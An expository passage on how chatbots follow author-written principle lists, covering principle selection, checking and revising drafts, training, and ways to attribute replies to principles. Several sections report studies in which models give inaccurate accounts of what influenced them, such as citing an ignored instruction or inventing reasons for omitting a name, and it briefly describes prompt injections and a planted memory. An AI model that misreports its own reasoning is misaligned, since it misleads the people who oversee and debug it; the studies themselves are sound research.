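The risk is that the selector leaves out a principle the reply needs. Suppose that the bot follows a principle in 85% of the relevant replies with the full list and 93% with a shorter one. Let *r* be the share of those replies for which the selector keeps the principle. If the bot never follows a principle it hasn't received, then

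adherence with the selector = 0.93 × *r*.

This equals the original 85% when *r* = 0.85 ÷ 0.93, or about 91.4%. Adherence rises to 88% if the selector keeps the principle 95% of the time, and falls to 79% if it keeps the principle 85% of the time.

The requirement is less strict if the bot sometimes does the right thing anyway. If it follows the omitted principle at a rate *d*, the break-even point becomes

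*r* = (0.85 − *d*) ÷ (0.93 − *d*),

which is about 81% when *d* is 50%. Sending one principle too many does little harm, so the selector should keep doubtful cases. A principle about allergies should go into every prompt, because even a rare omission could hurt someone.

How much selection can raise adherence depends on how much of the list it can leave out. Only two of the travel bot's ten principles are conditional as written, so selection would shorten the list by a fifth at most, which is unlikely to raise adherence by eight points. Selection could help much more with a list of eighty principles of which ten apply at a time.

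Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024) tested a coarser kind of selection in *ConstitutionalExperts*. They sorted training examples into two or three groups by meaning and had a model develop a separate list of principles for each group. The model examined wrong answers, then added, edited or deleted one principle at a time. A new input went to the group whose examples it most resembled, and only that group's principles entered the prompt.

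This routing raised F1 by about 2% on average across six datasets compared with a single list. Five datasets improved and one was unchanged. It was less reliable with prompts from other methods, and in one case F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

All six tasks were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a comment is hateful, and the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. Conversations are harder to match to a single group of principles. A parent's question about where to eat in Porto might match a group about food or one about families, but the chatbot would receive only one group's principles. The researchers suggest retrieving relevant principles from several groups instead, which would suit a chatbot better.

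Khatri tested a version in which the coding agent chose what to read, with a short hint to consult a set of topic files when needed. Its success rate was not detectably different from that with the full rule file. In the project with the slow tests, Claude Code ran the full suite 1.67 times per run, less often than when the whole file was always in the prompt. Khatri found this pattern only after the main analysis, in a handful of tasks, so it is weak evidence for selection.

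Selection can also hide a conflict. One of the earlier principles limits food answers to restaurants, and another requires an activity for children. A couple asking about dinner triggers only the first, and a family asking about beaches triggers only the second, so the principles in each prompt look consistent. The two appear together only when a family asks where to have dinner, and then no reply can satisfy both.

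If 20% of messages are about food and 10% come from families, and the two are unrelated, both conditions hold for 2% of messages. A test with 50 random messages would miss the combination 36% of the time. Even when both conditions hold, the selector may send only one of the principles. The reply then looks fine because the selector happened to leave out the conflicting principle. The author should therefore look for conflicts in the full list and write test conversations that combine conditions.

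### Drafting, checking and revising

The software can have a model check a draft reply against the principles and revise it before the user sees it. This takes at least two model calls per reply, and a third when the draft needs changes.

*Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) presents such a checker for simulated therapy patients that novice counsellors can practise with. Experienced counsellors shaped each patient through kudos, critiques and rewrites, as in ConstitutionMaker. In a pilot, 55 of 276 replies from GPT-4 did not follow the principles well enough or did not suit the conversation well enough. Some failed because a principle had too many parts or because there were too many principles. The model also applied conditional principles at the wrong time, for example by responding hesitantly to encouragement that nobody had given. Other replies broke no principle but sounded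 odd, such as "Hi" in the middle of a conversation.

The checker deals with each of these problems:

1. A model rewrites every principle as one or more yes-or-no questions. A principle about using short sentences and avoiding words like "anxious" becomes two questions.
2. It adds questions about ordinary conversation, such as whether the reply is consistent with what the patient said earlier.
3. It answers each question about the draft with "yes", "no" or "N/A", which means that the principle doesn't apply.
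4. If any answer is "no", it rewrites the draft using the answers.

For the travel bot, principle 10 would become "Does the reply mention an activity for the children?", with the answer "N/A" for a couple on honeymoon. A program can check principle 4 by counting words, without using a model.

Louie and colleagues tested the checker on 40 moments in conversations where GPT-4 had made one of these errors. Three expert counsellors ranked new replies produced with and without it. They ranked the checked reply higher for following the principles in 35% of cases and lower in 5%, with the rest tied. Overall, they ranked it higher in 30% and lower in 15%. The number of awkward replies fell from six of the 40 to one. Replies from a simpler checker without the separate questions mostly tied with unchecked replies, so the questions seem to matter.

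The paper reports a 30% improvement, which is the difference between 35% and 5%. This figure applies to cases chosen because something had gone wrong. If a fifth of all replies have such problems and a net 30% of those improve, about six replies in a hundred get better, provided the checker doesn't damage the others.

In the larger study, 25 counsellors wrote a median of five principles per patient. They rated patients with principles 0.8 points more authentic on a seven-point scale than patients based only on a written scenario. Among counsellors judging other people's patients, the difference was 0.31 points. These results support using principles but don't show how much the checker contributed, since only the patients with principles used it.

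Checking can also make replies worse. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, tested a method called Divide-Verify-Refine, which checks each constraint separately and revises the reply. With Llama-3.1-8B, 7.0% of the revised replies satisfied every constraint that a program could check. The paper's other results for the same model, without the method, average 11.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 6.5% with the method and 10.6% without it. Both models are small, and a larger one may revise more reliably, but a revised reply isn't necessarily better than the draft.

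Mistaken rejections cause some of the unnecessary rewriting. The strict judge in the earlier ten-principle example would send back about seven in ten flawless drafts, and each revision might drop the aquarium. The software can limit the damage by checking the revision too and keeping whichever version breaks fewer principles, or less important ones.

Revision can't satisfy principles 2, 4 and 5 when they conflict. Suppose the first draft lists ten places with reasons in 150 words. It exceeds the word limit, so the model removes the reasons. The new version fails principle 5, so the model restores the reasons and cuts the list to four places, which fails principle 2. Software that requires a "yes" to every question would keep revising forever. Roleplay-doh's procedure calls for a single rewrite, so the user would get a reply that still breaks a principle, and which one would depend on the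 rewrite.

The checker therefore needs the author's precedence rule and a limit on the number of attempts. If principle 5 ranks lowest, the checker can accept ten bare names and stop. It should also record which principles fail on each attempt. When the same three repeatedly fail in turn, they may well conflict, and the software can show the author the competing drafts.

### Training the model

Training can change how a model handles any list of principles, or it can build one particular list into the model's weights. Petridis and colleagues suggest the latter approach for ConstitutionMaker, using a bot's principles to generate training examples so that the model follows those principles more reliably.

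RECAST takes the first approach. Its training set has 29,939 examples with an average of 13.4 constraints each. Guo and colleagues started from existing requests and replies and looked for constraints that each reply already satisfied. Programs identified properties such as length and keywords, while a model identified others such as style. Models then added the constraints to each request and wrote new replies, and a vote among models selected the best reply. Building the set cost about $175, excluding training.

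The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of constraints that a reply satisfied. The table compares the final Qwen model with the maker's instruction-trained version by the share of replies that met every constraint.

| Constraints in the request | Qwen2.5-7B, maker's version | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on RECAST |
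|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5% | 16.5% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| All available (at least 15) | 3.0% | 7.0% |

Training helped with the longer lists, but at least 93% of replies to the hardest requests still broke a constraint. The paper also reports an average of 32.33% for the trained model, but that figure includes separate scores for constraints checked by programs and by models, so it is much higher than the share of replies that followed every constraint. The test requests came from the same collection as the training examples. On two outside benchmarks, the trained Llama model scored about three and six points higher than one trained on the original examples that RECAST started from.

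The constraints in each example came from a single reply that satisfied them all, so they were compatible. The examples therefore show a model how to satisfy many requirements together but give it little practice in deciding which requirement takes priority when they conflict.

Training one bot's own principles into the model also makes them harder to remove and to see. Removing a principle takes more training, and nobody can tell from the list that it is in the weights. A conflict between principles 2 and 3 would also produce contradictory training examples. Training on a particular list makes sense only after the author has resolved its conflicts and stopped changing it often.

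### Moving rules out of the list

Some rules might work better as settings than as sentences. While writing a principle to shorten the bot's replies, P13 in the ConstitutionMaker study said that natural language felt inefficient and that they couldn't be sure how the bot would interpret it. Participants like P13 imagined setting the length with a slider and showing the bot a sample layout for a list of recommendations instead of describing one.

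A slider makes the author's choice precise, but its effect depends on the software behind it. If the software only inserts "Stay under 60 words" into the prompt, replies can exceed the limit as easily as before. If it cuts the reply at 60 words, the limit always holds, but the last suggestion may end mid-sentence. Having a program count the words and send long drafts back for shortening is more useful, though it adds an extra step.

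P14 wanted to draw the "forks in the road" of a conversation, with different instructions depending on what the user does. Petridis and colleagues propose a state diagram, a chart of the stages a conversation can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The travel bot could have three stages:

| Stage | Principles specific to it | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | 1, 8, 9 | The bot knows the budget, dates, party size and diet |
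| Offering ideas | 2, 5, 10 | The traveller asks for a single pick |
| Recommending | 3, 5, 10 | The traveller asks for more ideas |

Principles 4, 6 and 7 apply throughout, and the author could also keep principle 8 in force later. Principles 2 and 3 no longer conflict because they belong to different stages. The joint conflict remains but is easier to spot, since principles 2 and 5 share a stage and the word limit covers all three. The software can also use the diagram to select and send only the current stage's principles.

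The ConstitutionMaker study tested neither sliders nor diagrams. Roleplay-doh, which adopted much of its interface the following year, kept the plain list, so its results don't show whether either idea improves adherence or helps authors avoid conflicts. Petridis and colleagues note that the hand-built conversation flows of older chatbots took a lot of time and labour to create. A diagram for a current chatbot could be much smaller, because the model writes the replies, but the system still has to recognise which stage the conversation is in. A single message can belong to two stages, as when a traveller asks, "Which of those would you pick, and what else is nearby?"

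## Showing which principle drove a reply

Before deleting, moving or rewriting a principle, the author has to know which one caused the bot's behaviour. Suppose a family asks the travel bot for one recommendation and it replies, "Go for Aveiro! It's flat enough for a pushchair, and the kids will love the canal boats." An attribution would show the author which principles caused the reply's tone, its single suggestion and its mention of canal boats.

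### Applying, satisfying and causing

A principle applies to a reply when its condition is true. The reply satisfies the principle when it does what the principle requires. The principle caused some feature of the reply if the reply would have lacked that feature without the principle. When an interface marks a principle as "used", the label could mean any of these.

Principles 6 (be warm) and 2 (at least ten suggestions) both apply to the Aveiro reply. The reply satisfies principle 6, but the bot might have been just as warm without being told, and it doesn't satisfy principle 2. A principle can even affect a reply it doesn't apply to. If the bot recommends a playground to a couple on their honeymoon, principle 10 is the likely cause, although no children are travelling.

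A judge model can check the first two properties by reading the conversation and the reply. To find the cause, someone has to compare replies generated with and without the principle. For a feature *F* and a principle *i*,

effect of *i* on *F* = (share of replies with *F* under the full list) − (share of replies with *F* when *i* is removed).

If the bot mentions a children's activity in 90% of its replies to families when principle 10 is present and in 60% when it is absent, the principle raises the rate by 30 percentage points. This average doesn't show whether the principle caused the bot to mention canal boats in one particular reply. Assuming the principle never prevents a mention, a third of the replies that mention an activity when it is present do so because of it (30 ÷ 90), but nobody can tell which ones, so a label on a single reply can only give the probability that the principle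 caused the mention.

### Asking the model

A user can ask the bot in one extra message which principles shaped its reply. The answer will usually sound plausible but may be wrong, so researchers have compared such answers with how the bot's replies change when they remove part of the prompt.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) divided prompts into three parts, removed each part in turn and recorded which removal changed the model's answer most often. They then asked the model which part mattered most. Six frontier models scored 81% on average. If one option is correct more often than the others, a model can score well by always choosing it, so the researchers also compared models with a fixed guess. Across nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, the best of 18 models beat the guess by an average of only 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even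 a perfect model would have gained less than a full point, because the guess is sometimes right, but there was clearly room for improvement.

One of the mistakes could easily happen with a principle list. The prompt asked how many hours two people would need for a jigsaw puzzle, and ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculated one. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five samples. Removing the instruction didn't change the answer, but removing the request for an answer in hours changed it every time. Yet when asked which part had mattered most, the model chose the instruction it had ignored. Similarly, the travel bot might name principle 2 as the reason for a reply with one suggestion, because "at least ten" is a prominent demand about the number of suggestions.

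Training improved the models' answers to such questions, but a trained Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did. The answers may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave, so an author could reasonably ask a different, stronger model.

### The October 2026 study of self-attribution

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report what influenced them without being given a list of options. The researchers attached a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure," to factual questions. The model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

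To find out whether the suggestion had influenced the answer, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four extra attempts. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or hadn't originally followed the suggestion. They left out cases in which two of the four attempts matched. By this test, agreeing with a suggestion is not evidence that the model relied on it, just as a friendly reply is not evidence that principle 6 influenced the model.

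The score was balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model named suggestions that had influenced it and how often it left out those that hadn't. A model that always writes "none" scores 50%. Eleven frontier models scored between 50% and 66% on 1,708 questions. Nine of them named between 1% and 31% of the influential suggestions, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 10% and GPT-6.1-sol at 17%. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had no influence.

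The researchers then trained each of four smaller open models on its own replies, after correcting only the final line according to the four extra answers. Balanced accuracy rose from 49–80% to 85–90%. Before training, Qwen3-8B named none of the suggestions that influenced it. Afterwards it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the others. It also improved, but only to 77%, on answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the user can't tell from the answer alone whether the suggestion mattered.

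The training examples contained user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after training for user suggestions and for three kinds of information absent from the training examples.

| Where the information appeared | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (in training) | 49% → 86% | 80% → 90% | 60% → 87% |
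| Tag attached to the question | 51% → 75% | 64% → 85% | 63% → 81% |
| User claiming to be an expert | 68% → 79% | 71% → 85% | 61% → 73% |
| Note in the system prompt | 62% → 63% | 72% → 68% | 52% → 58% |

The last row matters most for principles, which usually sit in the system prompt. Training left out system-prompt notes, tags and claims of expertise, yet the models improved on the last two. Zhou and colleagues had asked the models for information given "by the user, or in documents or passages", so they tested whether adding the system prompt to that list would help. The trained Qwen3-8B still named only 34 to 37% of the notes that had influenced it.

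The note's wording doesn't fully explain the failure either. The original note was labeled an answer key for grading only, which might discourage a model from mentioning it. But the trained Qwen3-8B did even worse with a neutral note that gave the answer as context. It followed a wrong note almost every time and mentioned the note in 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. The cause is unknown, and the researchers haven't tested whether adding system-prompt notes to the training would help.

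Some frontier models did much better with these notes, but not consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the answer key as an influence in 92% of the 40 cases where the key affected its answer, and never when it didn't. It also named the neutral note almost every time, whether or not the note had affected its answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never named the answer key, though it affected their answers in only 8 and 14 cases, respectively.

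All of these notes supplied the answer to a factual question, whereas a rule like "Stay under 60 words" affects the whole reply without supplying an answer. Models might be better or worse at reporting the influence of such a rule, and the study's short questions can't show which.

### Asking why something is missing

Authors often want to know why a reply lacks something, such as the reasons that principle 5 requires. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of question on three open models in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where the expected name was Einstein. They then inserted a sentence saying that the model should avoid Einstein into its reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. The expected name appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and in 7 to 44% afterwards,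 depending on the model and the sentence.

When asked why the name was missing, the models often gave a different reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. When the inserted sentence gave a reasonable-sounding justification, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 14% of replies, DeepSeek-R1 in 35% and Qwen3-235B in 71%. When the sentence expressed hatred of humans, the rates fell to 1–18%. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. The researchers describe asking the question after every reply, but 26 to 44% of that model's replies still included the expected name.

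A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the case of user-added principles, which are part of the prompt. Hao and colleagues put an instruction to leave out Abraham Lincoln in three different places and asked DeepSeek-R1 for the most important American presidents. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model's explanation cited the user's request to omit Lincoln. When it was in the system prompt, the model's stated reason was that it had prioritised presidents who changed the country's borders or its system of government. The experiment used only one question and one model, and the system prompt also said that the model's reasoning was private, which may have made the model less likely to disclose the instruction.

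An author can still use the bot's explanation as a guess to test. Zeng, Assis and Wang tried using models' self-reports to improve prompts. They found that the reports could provide useful hypotheses, but that the effects were small and depended on the task.

### Removing one principle at a time

A direct way to test such a guess is ablation, which means removing one principle and generating replies to the same conversation again. Testing all ten principles takes eleven versions of the list, the full one and ten that each omit a different principle. At 20 replies per version, one conversation requires 220 replies.

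The result answers a practical question, namely what would change if the author deleted this principle and kept the rest. But it runs into the problem that Chakrabarti raised about duplicates. Suppose that the travel bot's replies are informal at these rates:

| Principles about tone in the list | Informal replies |
|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 95% |
| 6 only | 94% |
| 7 only | 94% |
| Neither | 30% |

Removing either principle alone lowers the rate by one point, but removing both lowers it by 65, so ablating them one at a time leaves 63 points unexplained. The four extra answers in Zhou and colleagues' study have the same limitation, because the researchers removed one piece of information at a time. A model trained that way on this list would learn to report that its informal tone depended on neither principle.

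### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it, treats duplicates more fairly. Imagine adding the principles to an empty list in random order and recording how much each one changes the rate when it joins. If principle 6 arrives before principle 7, it raises the rate from 30% to 94%, or 64 points. If it arrives afterwards, it adds 1 point. The two orders are equally likely, so its Shapley value is

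(64 + 1) ÷ 2 = 32.5 points.

Principle 7 gets the same value, and the two add up to the full 65 points. This assumes that the other eight principles don't affect the tone.

For a list *N* of *n* principles, let *v(S)* be the rate of the feature when the list contains only the principles in *S*. The general formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v(S* ∪ {*i*}*)* − *v(S)*],

where the sum covers every subset *S* that doesn't contain principle *i*. The last bracket is the effect of adding *i* to that subset. The first is the probability that a random order places exactly the principles in *S* before *i*.

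Deleting principle 6 alone would make replies 1 point less informal, even though its Shapley value is 32.5. An author needs the single-removal result to decide whether to delete a principle, and the Shapley value to find out where the tone comes from.

The formula requires the rate for every subset of the list. Ten principles have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, which would take 20,480 replies at 20 replies per subset. Forty principles have about 1.1 trillion subsets. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares ways to reduce this computation. Storing and reusing each subset's result avoids testing the same subset repeatedly, but the number of subsets still doubles with every added principle.

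Their less compute-intensive method calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring principles at a time. With a window of three, it would start with principles 1, 2 and 3, leaving the rest of the list in place, then move on to 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and average the results for each principle. This takes 36 different versions of a ten-principle list. Principle 6 appears in three windows, two of which also contain principle 7, so its value is (32.5 + 32.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 22 points. This is much closer to 32.5 than the result of a single removal, but only because the duplicates are next to each other. If they were at opposite ends of the list, each would get 1 point again. Grouping principles by subject therefore makes this method more accurate too.

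Naudot and colleagues tested the methods by giving GPT-4.1 mini lists of 4 to 10 medical symptoms and measuring how much its diagnosis changed when they removed some. The window method's stability was between those of single removals and the full calculation. Because symptoms are facts rather than rules, the experiment is better evidence of how much computation each method needs relative to the others than of how accurate the methods would be on a list of principles.

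If the author already suspects that principles 6 and 7 are duplicates, the four versions of the list in the table above are enough to test this. The drop from 95% to 30% when both are removed is large enough to detect with a few dozen replies, but confirming the one-point drop from removing only one would take about 8,000 replies per version.

The standard formula for Shapley values assumes that any combination of components is possible, so it needs an adjustment if the author is comparing two wordings of the same principle, since no list would contain both. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) changes the formula to average only over the prompts in which a component could appear.

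### Fitting a simple model to random removals

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) estimate influence from far fewer versions. They developed the method to find which sentences in a document led a model to make a particular statement, rather than which ones merely support it. This is close to the difference between a principle causing a reply and a reply satisfying the principle. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause a claim that nothing in the document supports.

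For the travel bot, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Choose a statement from the reply, such as "the kids will love the canal boats".
2. Make a few dozen versions of the list, keeping or dropping each principle at random.
3. For each version, calculate how likely the model is to produce that statement, given the conversation and the reply up to that point.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts this probability by adding up a score for every principle in the list.

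Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the scores, which are the attribution, to the logit of the probability, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The logit can take any value, so the simple model can't predict a probability above 100%. They also use a fitting method that tends to set most scores to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

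The method calculates the probability of words the bot has already written, so it needs no new replies. But many chatbot users can't see those probabilities. They could instead generate replies with each version of the list and count how often the feature appears, which takes longer.

ContextCite with 32 removals matched or outperformed the alternatives, including single removals, on three benchmarks of questions and summaries. It was also tested on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to take over the model's reply, and ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source over 95% of the time. It might also help an author trace a sudden change in tone to a memory planted by a forwarded email. But a principle like "Be warm and informal" would be harder to detect than these injections, which were designed to dominate the reply.

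Adding up scores also misrepresents duplicates, because a sum of separate scores can't reflect that the second principle adds almost nothing once the first is there. A simple model of this kind, fitted to the informality rates in the table, correctly gives principles 6 and 7 equal scores. But it predicts 50% informal replies with neither principle and 87% with one, when the true rates are 30% and 94%.

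Another way to save money is to run the removals on a smaller model. *AttriBoT* (2024) tested this for single removals and found that smaller models gave attributions less faithful to the original model's. This is a serious drawback for principle lists, since even closely related models can respond differently to the same list.

### When the effect is something missing

When principles conflict, the main effect of one may be to make the reply break another. Suppose a traveller asks for ideas and the bot responds with only ten place names. The reply satisfies principle 2 (at least ten suggestions) and principle 4 (under 60 words) but not principle 5 (a reason for each). An interface that lists the principles a reply satisfies would show 2 and 4 without explaining why the reasons are missing. ContextCite can't trace the missing reasons directly either, because the reply has no words for them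 that a user could select.

The author can still measure how each principle affects adherence to principle 5. Suppose that the bot gives reasons at these rates:

| Principles in the list, besides 5 | Replies with a reason for each suggestion |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 10% |
| 2 only | 90% |
| 4 only | 85% |
| Neither | 95% |

Removing principle 4 raises the rate by 80 points and removing principle 2 raises it by 75, for a sum of 155, but removing both raises it by only 85. Single removals underestimated the influence of duplicates. Here they overestimate influence, because removing either principle is enough to bring the reasons back. The Shapley values are −45 points for principle 4 and −40 for principle 2, which add up to the principles' combined effect of −85.

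The single removals are more useful for repairing the list. They show the author that relaxing either the word limit or the number of suggestions would be enough. The same calculation works for interference.

A conflict between two principles can also produce a negative effect. Suppose travellers who ask which town to visit get exactly one suggestion in 70% of replies, and removing principle 2 raises this to 98%. Principle 2 then has an effect of −28 percentage points on giving a single suggestion. It seems to have done nothing in the 70% of replies that contain one suggestion, so the author would have to look at the other 30% to see its influence.

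### Labels, switches and replies side by side

An interface could present these results as a label on the reply, a switch for each principle, or pairs of replies generated with and without a principle. Trust Mediator, for instance, has switches and with-and-without scores.

A label is the easiest indicator to read but also the easiest to misunderstand. A label taken from a log of the memories or principles that the software put in the prompt is accurate, but it shows only what the model received. A label from a judge shows which principles the reply satisfies, so "followed principle 6" is a fair description but "because of principle 6" isn't.

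If the label comes from the bot's own account, many of the principles it names may be irrelevant. Suppose that two of ten principles influenced a reply, and that the bot is as accurate as the trained Qwen3-8B was about user suggestions. On average, it would name 1.7 of the two and 1.1 of the other eight, so about 40% of the principles it named would be wrong. The results for system-prompt notes suggest that it would also miss more of the principles that did influence the reply. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may trust such accounts too much, for instance by taking "none" as proof that nothing influenced the answer, but they didn't test how users respond.

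A switch lets the author see a principle's effect directly, but a single comparison is unreliable. For example, principle 10 raises the share of replies that mention a children's activity from 60% to 90%. If the author generates one reply with the principle and one without, there is a 36% chance (0.9 × 0.4) of the expected result, where only the reply with the principle mentions an activity. Both replies mention one 54% of the time, and the author might then conclude that the principle is useless. In 6% of comparisons, only the reply without the principle mentions one.

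Showing five replies with the principle and five without it would help, with counts above them of how many have the feature, such as "children's activity: 5 of 5 with principle 10, 3 of 5 without". The author could then also see how much replies vary when the list of principles stays the same. If two principles seem to be duplicates, one switch should turn off both.

These displays are proposals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions helped a language model check its own answers, and Naudot and colleagues left the effects on users to future research. A useful study would give people a faulty list of principles, vary which display they see, and measure whether they changed the right principle and whether the bot's replies improved. Asking people only whether the explanation helped would favour plausible explanations, including wrong ones.

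Travellers, unlike authors, can't edit the list of principles and may not know that it exists, so learning that principle 4 caused a short reply doesn't help them much. A "Show reasons" button under the ten bare place names would give them the reasons that the conflict removed.
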